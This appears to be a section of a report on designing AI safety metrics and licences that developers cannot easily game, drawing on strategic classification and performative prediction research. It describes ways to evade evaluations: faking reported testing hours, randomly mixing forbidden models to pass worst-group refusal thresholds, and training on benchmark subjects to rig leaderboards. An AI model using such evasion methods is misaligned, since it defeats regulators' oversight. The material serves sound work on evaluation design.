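Making a pass more valuable has the opposite effect here from in the previous section, where it led to more faking and required a higher threshold. If a pass were worth 1 or more in this example, every developer would strengthen its controls to 0, and every pass would be deserved. Góis and colleagues prove that the causal rule stays free of errors no matter how much more people become willing to spend.

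The theorem rests on strong conditions:

- The causal features and the hidden cause settle the outcome completely, with no element of chance.
- More of a causal feature never makes the outcome worse, whatever the hidden cause.
- A limited amount of the causal features can make up for the worst hidden cause.
- People know the rule, and the cost of a change depends only on its size.

The third condition is the hardest to accept in the case of AI, because no amount of training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes up for a security hole that lets a thief copy the model and undo the training. A regulator would need to measure both, and any other weakness that could cause a disaster by itself.

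When chance does affect the outcome, Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result. They train each rule on data from before anyone has responded to it, then measure its error after people respond. Their measure is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The causal rule's error has an upper limit, but the error of a rule that uses proxies can grow without limit. This contrast depends partly on the measure, since the share of wrong verdicts can never exceed 100 per cent.

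In their simulations, using the proxy did significant damage when it was much easier to change than the causal feature, and dropping it did slight damage when it was much harder to change. The researchers found similar patterns with the real incomes and ages of loan applicants, but they generated the hidden cause and the outcomes themselves, and their proxy was age, which applicants cannot change.

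### Two ways for old data to mislead

Horowitz and Rosenfeld explain the advantage of causal features by distinguishing two kinds of shift in the data. When people change a causal feature, more of them have high values, but a given value still implies the same chance of a good outcome. If 90 per cent of developers with strong access controls were safe before the metric was published, 90 per cent of the larger group with strong controls will be safe afterwards. Changing a proxy also changes what each value means. A high number of papers indicated a careful culture before the metric was published, but may indicate a large writing budget afterwards.

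The first kind of shift is much easier to handle, but it occurs alone only if the causal feature is independent of the hidden causes. Suppose careful companies also tended to have strong controls. Part of their good record would be due to their culture, and a careless company that installed the same controls would have a worse record. This correlation between care and controls seems likely among AI developers, so a regulator should expect improvements in even a causal indicator to bring somewhat less safety than past records suggest.

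Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested a method that predicts how people will respond and how their outcomes will then change. They used real data on card fraud and spam, with simulated responses and outcomes. On the fraud data, their method was right 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for a method that allowed for gaming but assumed outcomes never change.

In the spam experiment, one causal feature was designed to be helpful within its usual range and harmful beyond it. The method that ignored causal effects pushed people past the safe range, and 7.2 per cent of cases went from a good outcome to a bad one. Its estimated accuracy was 91.2 per cent, but its true accuracy was 84.0 per cent. An AI safety measure could easily behave like this feature. For example, more automatic alerts help human monitors up to a point, after which the monitors start to ignore them.

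Dropping features also hurt performance more in these experiments than in the simulations by Góis and colleagues. Horowitz and Rosenfeld found that their method's accuracy fell slowly when they mislabeled causal features as proxies and proxies as causal, but quickly and sharply when they discarded the same features. The difference probably arises because their method is given information about how hard each feature is to change, so it can use a proxy and correct for the faking. A regulator without that information cannot make the correction, and has more reason to leave out any proxy that looks easy to fake.

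### Learning the causes from developers' responses

A regulator without a causal graph might learn one by publishing a rule and watching what happens. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university whose records show that successful students had good school grades and parents with expensive cars. If the university rewards expensive cars, applicants will rent them for the visit day. Cars will then predict success less well, and the university will see this in its data and give them less weight. If it rewards grades, applicants will study harder and do better as students, so grades will still predict success.

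If two features always have the same value in past records, every way of dividing the weight between them fits those records equally well. Records from before people responded to the metric therefore could not show how much each feature matters. When people respond, they change one feature without the other, which makes it possible to tell their effects apart.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that a simple procedure recovers the true effect of every feature. The decision-maker publishes weights, observes a batch of people and their outcomes, fits new weights to all the data so far, and repeats. The procedure reveals the effects only of features that people change. With an ordinary method of choosing between equally good fits, it can keep rewarding one feature forever, so the procedure puts a large weight on features that nobody has changed yet. The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root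 of the number of people observed, so halving it takes four times as many people. Doubling the number of features takes roughly eight times as many people for the same guarantee.

Yan and colleagues count rounds instead of people. They reward one feature at a time. With *n* features, they recover the whole graph in *n* rounds for one class of costs and in up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 rounds for a wider class. Ten indicators at one round a year would therefore take ten years in the first case and up to 45 in the second. They also assume that no hidden variable affects two others at once, so their results don't cover the graph above, where careful culture is such a variable.

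Even when a regulator can learn which indicators are useless, it has to reward them to find out, and developers will neglect other work in the meantime. Bechavod and colleagues point out that a bank would not want to ignore most of what it knows about borrowers just to learn which facts matter, and a safety regulator has more to lose than a bank.

The larger obstacle is that serious failures are rare. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance of a severe incident each year, and a safeguard would halve it. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), showing that the safeguard works would take about 4,700 developer-years with it and as many without it. An industry of 20 developers would need about 470 years and would have around 70 severe incidents in that time.

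Frequent outcomes are much easier to learn from. If a safeguard cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 10 to 5 per cent, about 430 attacks on each version are enough to detect the difference. The regulator would then know that the safeguard reduces successful attacks, but would need other evidence to know whether it also prevents disasters.

Causation is easier to test in AI than in lending or university admissions, because an auditor can copy a model, add a safeguard to one copy and attack both, but cannot copy a borrower and vary only their education. This kind of experiment reveals which way causation runs. The auditor can run it before any developer has responded to a badly chosen metric, and without waiting for an incident. It works for safeguards inside the model, but is of little use for staffing, security culture or the independence of a safety team, which an auditor cannot copy.

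### Causal indicators with measurements that can be faked

Most of these models let the regulator see the causal feature itself. In practice it sees a report. Adversarial testing, in which staff attack their own model to find its weaknesses, makes the model safer if they fix what they find. Hours of such testing would therefore be a causal indicator. But the regulator receives a figure for hours, and a developer can raise that figure by testing more or by filling in timesheets more generously. The graph needs another point:

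safety ← hours of testing → reported hours ← false reporting

The activity behind the reported hours improves safety, but the reported figure itself has no causal effect on safety. It is a proxy, so the guarantees for causal features do not cover it. The figure is protected if developers are better off earning it honestly than faking it, the same condition that protects letters of recommendation. Inspections, access to logs and penalties for false reports all help to meet that condition.

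False reports also spoil the learning process. Bechavod and colleagues restrict their results to real changes, because a faked change never affects the outcome and so can't show whether the feature matters. Faked changes may also mislead the regulator. If developers double their reported testing hours without doing more testing, safety will not improve, and a regulator that trusts the figures will conclude that testing is useless and give it less weight.

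A developer has less reason to fake a pass if an undeserved pass will later hurt it. In the worked example of Góis and colleagues, a pass is worth 0.5, and developers as a group are better off under the strict causal rule than under the rule that fits the old data if the holder of an undeserved pass later loses more than about 0.43. A borrower may well face a loss of that size, since a home buyer who cannot afford the loan eventually loses the house. But much of the harm from an unsafe AI system falls on other people, so the developer's own loss will often be too small unless the law makes the developer pay for the damage.

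## Theory: revising a metric after developers have responded to it

A regulator that cannot find a metric that developers can raise only by making their systems safer may publish an imperfect one and revise it after seeing how developers respond, much as bank supervisors revise their stress-test models every year. Developers will respond to each revision in turn, so the regulator needs to know whether the metric will eventually stop changing and whether the final version will be good.

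*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the theory of this feedback. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

### One metric through several revisions

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, provide a model simple enough to follow by hand. Each developer has true safety *s* and gaming ability *g*. The regulator publishes a weight *b*, observes a score *x* and estimates the developer's safety as *b·x*. Developers want a high estimate, but each further point of faking costs them more than the last. A developer stops where the next point would cost as much as it brings in, which gives it the score

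*x = s + b·g*

A higher published weight therefore leads to more faking. Suppose that safety and gaming ability are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. Assuming zero means is harmless because the regulator can subtract any boost that all developers share. The regulator wants a low mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between its estimate and true safety. If it ignored the metric and treated every developer as average, its error would be 1.

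Before the regulator publishes a weight, nobody fakes and the best weight is 1. The regulator publishes that weight, developers respond, and the regulator then publishes the weight that best fits the new data. After a published weight of *b*, the best fit is 1/(1 + *b*²), because faking adds *b*² to the variance of the scores without adding any information about safety.

| Published weight | Error after developers respond | Weight that best fits the new data |
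|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 0.68 (where refitting settles) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 (the lowest error) | 0.29 | 0.74 |

The weight of 1 fitted the old data perfectly, but once developers respond to it, the metric is no better than having no metric. Each refit then overshoots, alternately too low and too high, by smaller amounts until the weight settles at 0.68. The error rises from 0.31 to 0.45 at the second revision, and a regulator that stopped at a weight of 0.61 would end with a smaller error than one that kept refitting until the weight settled.

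### Stable and optimal rules

The general theory describes the response with a distribution map, which assigns to each rule the data that people produce once that rule is in force. In the example, the map takes a weight *b* to a population of developers with scores *s + b·g*. Let *R(b, b′)* be the error of weight *b′* on the data that developers produce in response to weight *b*. Here it equals (1 − *b′*)² + *b*²*b′*². Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for a rule:

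- A weight *b* is performatively stable if *R(b, b)* ≤ *R(b, b′)* for every *b′*. No other weight fits the data it produces any better, so refitting returns the same weight.
- A weight *b* is performatively optimal if *R(b, b)* ≤ *R(b′, b′)* for every *b′*. No other weight would have a lower error once developers had responded to that other weight.

The stable weight in the example is 0.68 and the optimal weight is 0.59. In game theory, a stable rule corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where each side does the best it can against what the other is already doing. An optimal rule corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one side moves first, taking the other's response into account.

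A regulator can test a rule for stability by refitting it once. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that testing for optimality is much harder because it requires knowing how people would respond to every other rule. They add that in general neither property implies the other.

Even the easier test requires data on true safety after every round. A regulator that refits its metric to incident reports instead will end up with a metric that is stable only as a predictor of reported incidents.

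### When refitting settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable rule if

sensitivity < curvature ÷ smoothness

Sensitivity is how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit, measured by the average distance the data points must shift to turn the old data set into the new one. Curvature is how sharply the fitting error rises as the rule moves away from the best one, so high curvature means that the data determine the best rule precisely. Smoothness (a high figure means less smooth) is how much a one-unit change in the data can alter the slope of the fitting error, and so how strongly it can affect the fitted rule. Refitting therefore settles when developers respond weakly and the data clearly determine the best fit.

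Each revision leaves at most a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the stable rule. That fraction is sensitivity times smoothness, divided by curvature. If it is 0.5, seven revisions are enough to close 99 per cent of the original distance. If it is 0.9, 44 revisions are needed to guarantee the same result, which would take 44 years for a regulator that revises annually.

The worked example falls outside the theorem's technical conditions, but the same reasoning explains its behaviour. Near the stable weight, raising the published weight by 0.10 lowers the next refitted weight by about 0.06, so the swings die out. If gaming ability instead has a variance of 9, the stable weight drops to 0.40, and near it a rise of 0.10 lowers the next refitted weight by about 0.12. The swings then grow until the weight alternates forever between about 0.13 and 0.87. A low weight discourages faking,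 which makes the scores look trustworthy, so the regulator raises the weight and the faking returns. The error alternates between 0.76 and 5.2, the higher being about five times the error from ignoring the metric. In this example, cycling starts once the variance of gaming ability exceeds four times the variance of safety.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that refitting can fail as soon as sensitivity reaches the limit. They used 18,357 real credit records to simulate a lender whose applicants could alter three of their ten features, including the number of open credit lines. Refitting settled within a few rounds when applicants altered these features slightly, but never settled when they altered them a lot. Because the applicants' responses followed a formula, the simulation shows that both outcomes can occur with realistic features, but not which one to expect.

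Some problems have no stable rule. In a case adapted from the same paper, a regulator publishes the probability that a developer will have a serious incident. If the figure is one half or more, the developer takes care and has no incident. If it is lower, the developer relaxes and has one. Refitting the forecast to the outcome therefore gives 0 after any figure of one half or more and 1 after any lower figure, so the forecast keeps alternating between 0 and 1. A sharp pass mark can cause the same kind of jump.

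### Committing to a low weight

To prove that the best weight to commit to is lower than any positive stable weight, Frankel and Kartik split the regulator's error into two parts. Information loss is the variation in safety that the scores cannot explain even when the regulator uses them as well as possible. Misallocation loss is the error added by using a weight other than the one that best fits the data. At a stable weight, misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero, so a small cut in the weight adds very little of it. The cut also reduces faking, which makes the scores more informative. In the example, cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.67 lowers information loss by about 0.0064 and adds about 0.0004 of misallocation loss.

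When gaming ability is independent of safety, the right discount is fairly modest: Frankel and Kartik show that the optimal weight is between 79 and 100 per cent of the stable one. The discount should be larger when gaming ability varies more, so a regulator with only a rough idea of how much developers differ could still choose a sensible one. If all developers had the same gaming ability, no discount would be needed, as with equal gaming costs in the threshold model. The advice to discount can reverse if the designer values gaming ability for its own sake, as a college might if pupils who prepare well for tests also study well.

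Keeping the commitment is difficult. Once developers have responded to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.74. Switching to 0.74 by surprise would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26, but only until developers responded to the new weight, when the error would rise to 0.37. Still, in any single year an analyst with the data could show that the official weight was too low. The safest developers could also reasonably complain that a low weight understates their lead. As with the pass lottery described earlier, developers who expect the regulator to give in will fake as if it already had. A regulator might protect itself by writing the weight into law or by allowing changes only at a scheduled review.

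Publication creates a further problem, because outsiders have not committed to using the lower weight. An insurer can multiply a score based on a weight of 0.59 by 1.25 to get the estimate that best fits the current data. If enough insurers and customers do this, developers will have as much reason to fake as under a higher official weight. Frankel and Kartik make the related point that in a competitive market, a bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses out to rivals that use it fully, so the market ends up at the stable rule. A regulator's restraint is therefore most effective when the regulator itself controls the consequences that matter to developers, such as a licence or a fine.

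### How often to revise

The analysis so far assumes that developers adapt fully between revisions. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) let both sides learn gradually and find that their relative speed decides who leads. If the decision-maker revises much more slowly than people adapt, people treat the current rule as fixed, and the decision-maker can move towards the best rule to commit to. If the decision-maker revises much faster, people choose their behaviour with the next revision in mind. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to make the pricing algorithm raise fares, then logged back on.

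An AI developer can retrain a model many times while a regulator consults on one rule change, so the regulator will usually be slower to adapt. This works as a form of commitment only if the regulator uses the time to compare results after developers have responded. In the worked example, a regulator that tried weights of 0.5, 0.61 and 0.8 would see errors of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.45, and would look for a better weight near 0.6. A regulator that only refits ends up at 0.68, however long it waits between revisions.

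Zrnic and colleagues prove that the decision-maker and the people it assesses both do better if the people lead, when the decision-maker uses logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) and people can alter their features but not their true outcomes. However, their model treats the whole population's behaviour as one choice, whereas AI developers choose separately. Competing developers might all benefit from faking less, but each would still gain by faking more than its rivals.

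### Stable signals and penalties

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that refitting can settle even when predictions affect the world very strongly. He gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. In his basic model, the average outcome is

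*α* × stable signal + *β* × prediction

The stable signal is whatever does not depend on the prediction, such as the quality of the video. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 3. Each refit then adds three times the previous prediction to the stable signal, so the predictions grow without limit. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large predictions to the fitting error. A penalty of size *δ* divides every refitted prediction by 1 + *δ*. With *δ* = 5, only half of the previous prediction carries over into the next, and the predictions settle at one third of the stable signal.

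At that point the videos are in the right order but the numbers are wrong. Hardt concludes that refitting preserves rankings but not absolute values, which would be little help to a regulator that needs the values to apply a pass mark. Even the ranking is preserved only if the feedback is equally strong for everyone. By his formula for unequal feedback, with no penalty, a developer with a signal of 0.8 and a feedback of 0.5 settles at 1.6, above a developer with a signal of 1 and no feedback, who settles at 1.

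These results concern predictions that change the outcome. A safety score could do that, for example if a poor score led inspectors to make the developer fix its systems. Gaming does not change the outcome. Hardt lets the mix of features shift in almost any way, but assumes that the expected outcome for given features still follows his formula. Gaming breaks that assumption because it changes how much safety a given score implies. In the worked example, the refitted weight is 1/(1 + *b*²), which is not a fixed signal plus a multiple of the last weight, so his theorem does not apply.

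Penalties are still useful there. A penalty of 0.26 makes refitting settle at 0.59, the best weight to commit to. When gaming ability has a variance of 9, a penalty of 1 stops the cycling and the weight settles at 0.29, with an error of 0.57, compared with a lowest possible error of 0.56. A regulator could therefore commit to a published formula for revising the weight, with the penalty built in, instead of defending one fixed number for years. It would still need some idea of how much gaming ability varies to choose the penalty.

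Too large a penalty makes a metric stable but nearly useless. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. With a variance of 9 and a penalty of 9, the weight on the metric settles at 0.09 and the error is 0.82, not much lower than the error from ignoring the metric.

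### Drawing the rule at random

Without a penalty, a stable rule may be very hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that just beyond the point where refitting is sure to converge, computing a stable rule is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in general games, for which no efficient method is known. This is a greater obstacle for a model with thousands of parameters than for a metric with five weights.

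In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the obstacle by allowing the decision-maker to draw its rule at random from those it has already tried. Their proof uses regret, the total error of the published rules minus the total error that the best single rule would have had on the same data. The cycle between 0.13 and 0.87 has high regret because its error averages 3.0, while a constant weight of 0.22 would have averaged 0.78 on the same scores.

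Some revision methods guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero whatever data arrive. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a decision-maker uses such a method and then draws at random from all the rules the method produced, this mixture is stable to within the average regret, meaning that no single rule would do noticeably better on the data the mixture generates. The proof works because the decision-maker publishes each rule before that round's data arrive. Chance differences between observed and expected errors then cancel out over time, leaving only the regret.

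The theorem assumes nothing about how people respond. A related version covers responses that depend on every earlier rule. This matters because a developer that has built tools for gaming one version of a metric will still have them for the next. The method also does not depend on secrecy, since the regulator can draw a rule and publish it before developers act.

One method of this kind is to refit to the data from all rounds, not just the latest. In the cycling example, the weights then run 1, 0.10, 0.18, 0.24 and so on, reaching 0.38 by the tenth round and approaching the stable weight of 0.40. The regulator would therefore not need the lottery in this example.

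The main drawback is the number of revisions needed. For many kinds of error, average regret falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a much faster method, which needs roughly *d* × log(1/*ε*) revisions for a rule with *d* weights and a tolerance of *ε*. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 46 revisions, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The paper also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is this small. A company that updates its model weekly could make 46 revisions within a year, but a regulator that revises its metric annually would need 46 years.

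A regulator can have low regret in this sense and still have high error, because this kind of regret compares rules on data that other rules produced. Podimata's survey describes a stricter measure, Stackelberg regret, which compares the published rules with the best fixed rule after people have responded to that fixed rule. In the cycling example, ordinary regret compares the published rules with a weight of 0.22, which has an error of 0.78. Stackelberg regret compares them with a weight of 0.33, which would have had an error of 0.56 if the regulator had published it throughout.

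### Stable metrics with little information

In the worked example, the share of the variation in true safety that a stable metric explains happens to equal the stable weight. Both are 0.68 when gaming ability has a variance of 1 and 0.40 when the variance is 9. If gaming ability were spread thirty times as widely as safety (a variance of 900), both would be 0.1. Refitting would give the same weight every time, so the regulator would have no statistical reason to change the metric, even though it explains so little.

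No other weight would help much in that case. But Frankel and Kartik describe cases where the only positive stable weight is almost as bad as ignoring the data, while the best committed weight is almost perfect. These cases arise when the least safe developers are also the best at gaming the metric. That may well be realistic, since Frankel and Kartik make a similar point about online sellers: those unscrupulous enough to buy fake reviews may also cut corners on quality.

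Suppose the correlation between safety and gaming ability is −0.999, and gaming ability has a standard deviation of 0.26, about a quarter that of safety. At a weight of 1.8, faking by unsafe developers roughly halves the gaps between scores, and the weight restores them almost exactly. The metric then explains more than 99 per cent of the variation in safety. At the stable weight of 3.8, faking closes the gaps almost completely, and the metric explains 3 per cent. If the correlation were −0.99, the stable metric would explain 31 per cent, and the best committed metric would still explain about 99 per cent.

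Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart stable and optimal rules can be, and the limit shrinks as people respond less. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that this limit can be too loose to be useful. In a version of their counterexample, a rule is a number *θ* between −1 and 1, the data *z* always equal 0.75*θ*, and the loss is *θ*²/2 − *θz*. The best fit to the latest data is *θ* = *z*, so each refit shrinks *θ* by a quarter and the rule converges to zero. But the loss after the data respond is −0.25*θ*², which is highest at zero. Each revision therefore lowers the regulator's loss on the previous round's data but raises it once the data respond. Widening the range of *θ* can make the gap in loss between the stable and optimal rules arbitrarily large, even though the example satisfies the condition for refitting to converge.

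A metric that has needed no revision for years may be accurate, or developers may have adapted to it so thoroughly that reweighting the same data no longer helps. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate check, such as an unannounced inspection.

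## Theory: what no fully public test can achieve

Better weights, better features and careful revision help a metric stay informative, but some requirements cannot be enforced by any formula that relies on outside evidence. There are also dangers that the test does not cover. A regulator deciding what to publish needs to know which of these problems secrecy would solve.

### A licence that only safe developers want

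Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator that can observe only how a model behaves. The regulator publishes a menu of licences. A developer pays a fixed fee to enter the market and picks a licence, which limits its earnings based on its model's test results. The menu works perfectly if every compliant developer can expect to earn more than the fee and no non-compliant developer can, so non-compliant developers choose to stay out.

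An ordinary pass-or-fail test can serve as a licence. Suppose the fee is 15, a pass is worth 250, and the test has the conventional 5 per cent error rate, so an unsafe developer has a one-in-20 chance of passing by luck. That developer expects to earn 12.5, which is less than the fee, so it doesn't apply. If a pass were worth 400, it would expect to earn 20 and would apply. To deter unsafe developers, the regulator therefore has to keep their chance of passing at or below the fee divided by the value of a pass, which is 6 per cent in the first case and 3.75 per cent in the second.

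Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect menu exists if and only if the evidence distributions of the non-compliant developers form a closed convex set. A developer's evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test outcome for that developer. A set is convex if it includes every random mixture of its members. It is closed if it includes its own boundary, so a developer exactly on the threshold must count as non-compliant.

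### Three forbidden models and their mixture

Singh and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a test that has three possible outcomes and a regulator that forbids three distributions. A developer that owns all three forbidden models can send each request to one of them at random.

| Model | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forbidden model | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Second forbidden model | 35% | 30% | 35% |
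| Third forbidden model | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Equal mixture of the three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Whatever a licence pays for each outcome, its expected value to the mixture is the average of its expected values to the three forbidden models. If none of the three can expect to recover the fee, neither can the mixture. But the mixture is not on the regulator's list, so it is compliant under the regulator's rule and the licence should attract it. Any licence that does so also attracts at least one forbidden model.

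The same averaging applies to any mixture, so the developers that a menu deters always form a convex set. Conversely, if the forbidden developers form a closed convex set, a flat boundary can separate them from any compliant developer outside it. The regulator can use that boundary to design a licence that pays the compliant developer more than the fee and every forbidden developer at most the fee.

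Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which evidence accumulated over many outcomes. One regulator compared the developer's record with each of the three forbidden distributions separately. The record matched none of them, so the regulator granted a licence, even though every answer came from a forbidden model. A second regulator tested the record against all possible mixtures of the three, and the developer did not get a licence.

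### Checklists, worst-group thresholds and averages

Suppose a regulator requires chatbots to refuse more than 70 per cent of dangerous requests about chemistry and more than 70 per cent of those about computer attacks. This rule is both a short checklist and a worst-group threshold, since a chatbot passes only if the lower of its two scores is above 70 per cent. Either requirement alone would satisfy the theorem's condition, but the two together do not.

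| Developer | Chemistry requests refused | Computer-attack requests refused | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 95% | 55% | No |
| H | 55% | 95% | No |
| J, which uses G's or H's model at random | 75% | 75% | Yes |

By the averaging argument, any licence that is worth more than the fee to J is also worth more than the fee to G or H. J's scores also make it look better than it is, because a user who keeps repeating a refused chemistry request will soon reach H's model, which answers 45 per cent of such requests.

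Singh and colleagues show that a threshold on a score satisfies the condition at every level only if a mixture never scores higher than its best component. An average has this property, because a mixture's average lies between those of its components. The lower of two scores does not, because it is 55 for both G and H but 75 for their mixture, J. Longer checklists usually fail for the same reason.

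The regulator could treat every mixture of non-compliant distributions as non-compliant too, which mathematicians call taking the convex hull. This restores deterrence but excludes some compliant developers. In the example, developers with scores of 100 and 70, or 70 and 100, are non-compliant. Every mixture of the two has scores that add up to 170, so the regulator would have to demand a total above 170, or an average above 85. That rule would exclude a compliant developer that refuses 80 per cent of requests on both topics. If compliant developers were spread evenly over all the possible pairs of scores, it would exclude half of them.

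A lower threshold on the average would let the safe developer pass, but dangerous ones would pass too. With a threshold of 70, G passes despite answering 45 per cent of requests about computer attacks. Averages therefore suit harms that add up across topics, such as everyday errors, but not dangers where one weak spot is enough for a disaster.

Averages are also easy to game when developers know the tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, a developer would have to train on to top a leaderboard of 22 models. It assumes that training on a subject produces a perfect score in it and changes nothing else. The median model needed 16 subjects if the leaderboard used the average score, and 44.5 if it used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats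 on each subject, averaged over subjects.

However, the mean win rate fails the convexity condition. Against a rival that refuses 70 per cent of requests on both topics, G and H each win one comparison, while J wins both. A developer's win rate also changes whenever a competitor releases a new model, so it would be an odd basis for a safety licence.

A regulator with plenty of data can do better than the theorem suggests. The averaging argument treats the evidence behind a licence as a single draw. With thousands of independent answers, the regulator can estimate the refusal rate for each topic separately, and J's record looks different from G's. The regulator could then enforce both thresholds with few mistakes, except for developers with refusal rates close to 70 per cent. The restriction matters most where evidence is scarce, as with serious incidents.

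### A licence that grows with the evidence

Singh and colleagues also describe a licence that works like a series of bets. Suppose more than 90 per cent of a model's answers must be safe. The licence starts out worth 15, the same as the fee. Each safe answer multiplies its value by 1.1 and each unsafe answer multiplies it by 0.1, with the final value capped at 250. If exactly 90 per cent of answers are safe, the expected value before the cap stays at 15, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the developer cannot expect to make a profit. If 98 per cent are safe, the value grows by about 5 per cent per answer in the long run and is very likely to be 250 after 300 answers. Knowing the formula does not help a developer pass, because only a higher share of safe answers raises the expected value.

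They tested a related licence on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training photographs, 95 per cent of the water birds appear on water, so a model can do well by using the background instead of the bird. The non-compliant developer's model was trained in the standard way and often relied on the background. The compliant developer used a method that improves performance on the group where a model does worst. The regulator's forbidden set contained every mixture of the standard model with random guessing. The regulator used the first 300 samples to find the forbidden distribution closest to each developer's.

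With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the compliant developer's licence grew to the cap, while the other developer never recovered its fee. The difference came from the hard cases, such as water birds on land. This shows the method can work on real images with a moderate amount of data. But neither developer tried to game the test, and the regulator built its forbidden set around the model it wanted to exclude, whereas a real regulator would have to describe unsafe models it has never seen.

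A simulated fairness rule illustrates how an approximate test can keep some compliant developers out of the market. The rule allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and the regulator used a convenient statistic that tends to overstate the gap for compliant developers. No unfair developer could expect a profit, but developers entered the market only if their gap was about 0.45 or less.

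These guarantees all assume that developers are rational and know how their own models behave. A company may pay the fee and enter anyway if it overrates its model's safety or values a market presence for other reasons, such as attracting investors, and the scheme would not physically stop it. The guarantees also cover only what the evidence reveals, so they fail if a developer has gamed the test. Singh and colleagues chose outside evidence because trade secrecy often keeps regulators from seeing more. An auditor with access to the company could check which models it runs and how it routes requests, and so forbid J's random mixture directly.

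### Dangers that the evaluator does not know about

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a test that is accurate on everything it covers but does not cover everything that matters. In the paper's model, an evaluator knows some of the tasks that society needs AI systems to do well, and a developer may know others. The evaluator wants an AI system that does well on all tasks, weighted by their social importance.

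If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer can do badly on every other task without lowering its score. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring formula guarantees the best outcome for society when the evaluator's set is incomplete. For any formula, a missing task could be important enough, and different enough from the published ones, that another model would be better for society. The theorem doesn't mean that every published test fails. If training a model to refuse chemistry requests also makes it refuse biology requests, testing only chemistry may do little harm.

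Truong and colleagues propose drawing a task at random from a pool that the developer has not seen. The developer then maximises its expected score, weighting each task by how likely it thinks the task is to appear. A developer that knows of a danger therefore has a reason to fix it even if the evaluator has never heard of it, because the developer does not know that the evaluator cannot ask about it.

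This effect requires the pool of tasks to be secret, not just the draw. If the regulator publishes a pool of 1,000 tasks and keeps only the draw private, the developer has to prepare for all 1,000, but it gains nothing from working on a danger outside the pool. A developer has an incentive to go further only if it doesn't know what the pool contains and thinks the evaluator may know more than it does.

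Truong and colleagues limit how badly a random draw can go wrong:

loss ≤ 4*B* × distance between the developer's beliefs and social importance

The loss is the gap between the best performance society could get and the performance it gets, both weighted by importance. *B* is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on a single task. The distance, known as total variation, is the share of probability that would have to move between tasks to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose three dangers account for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of social importance, but the developer expects them to come up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The distance is 0.1, so the loss is at most 4 × 0.1 × *B*, or 0.4*B*. If the developer's beliefs match social importance exactly, the loss is zero. Since the loss cannot exceed *B*, the formula gives no useful limit once the distance reaches 0.25.

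### How repeated tests leak the pool

A score from one random task is very noisy, so an evaluator would want to use several. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of 20 tasks from a large pool has a standard deviation of about 0.07. But if the evaluator publishes the tasks after each round so that outsiders can check the scores, developers learn which tasks the evaluator tends to choose.

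Truong and colleagues model a developer that begins with beliefs matching social importance and updates them as tasks appear. When *k* tasks appear in each of *t* rounds, and |*F*| is the number of tasks that matter, the developer gives the observed tasks a weight of *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|) and its original beliefs the rest. The loss is then at most

4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|)

With 1,000 tasks and 20 revealed per round, this gives the following limits.

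| Round | Tasks revealed so far, counting repeats | Weight on revealed tasks | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2% | 0.08*B* |
| 5 | 100 | 9% | 0.36*B* |
| 10 | 200 | 17% | 0.67*B* |
| 17 | 340 | 25% | More than *B*, so no information |

The guarantee therefore stops being informative at about the seventeenth round. The actual loss may be much smaller than these limits. A tighter version of the same proof also gives 2*B* instead of 4*B*, which would keep the guarantee informative until the fiftieth round. The pace of leakage also depends on the developer's confidence in its original beliefs, which the formula counts as 1,000 observations. A less confident developer would adapt to the revealed tasks sooner.

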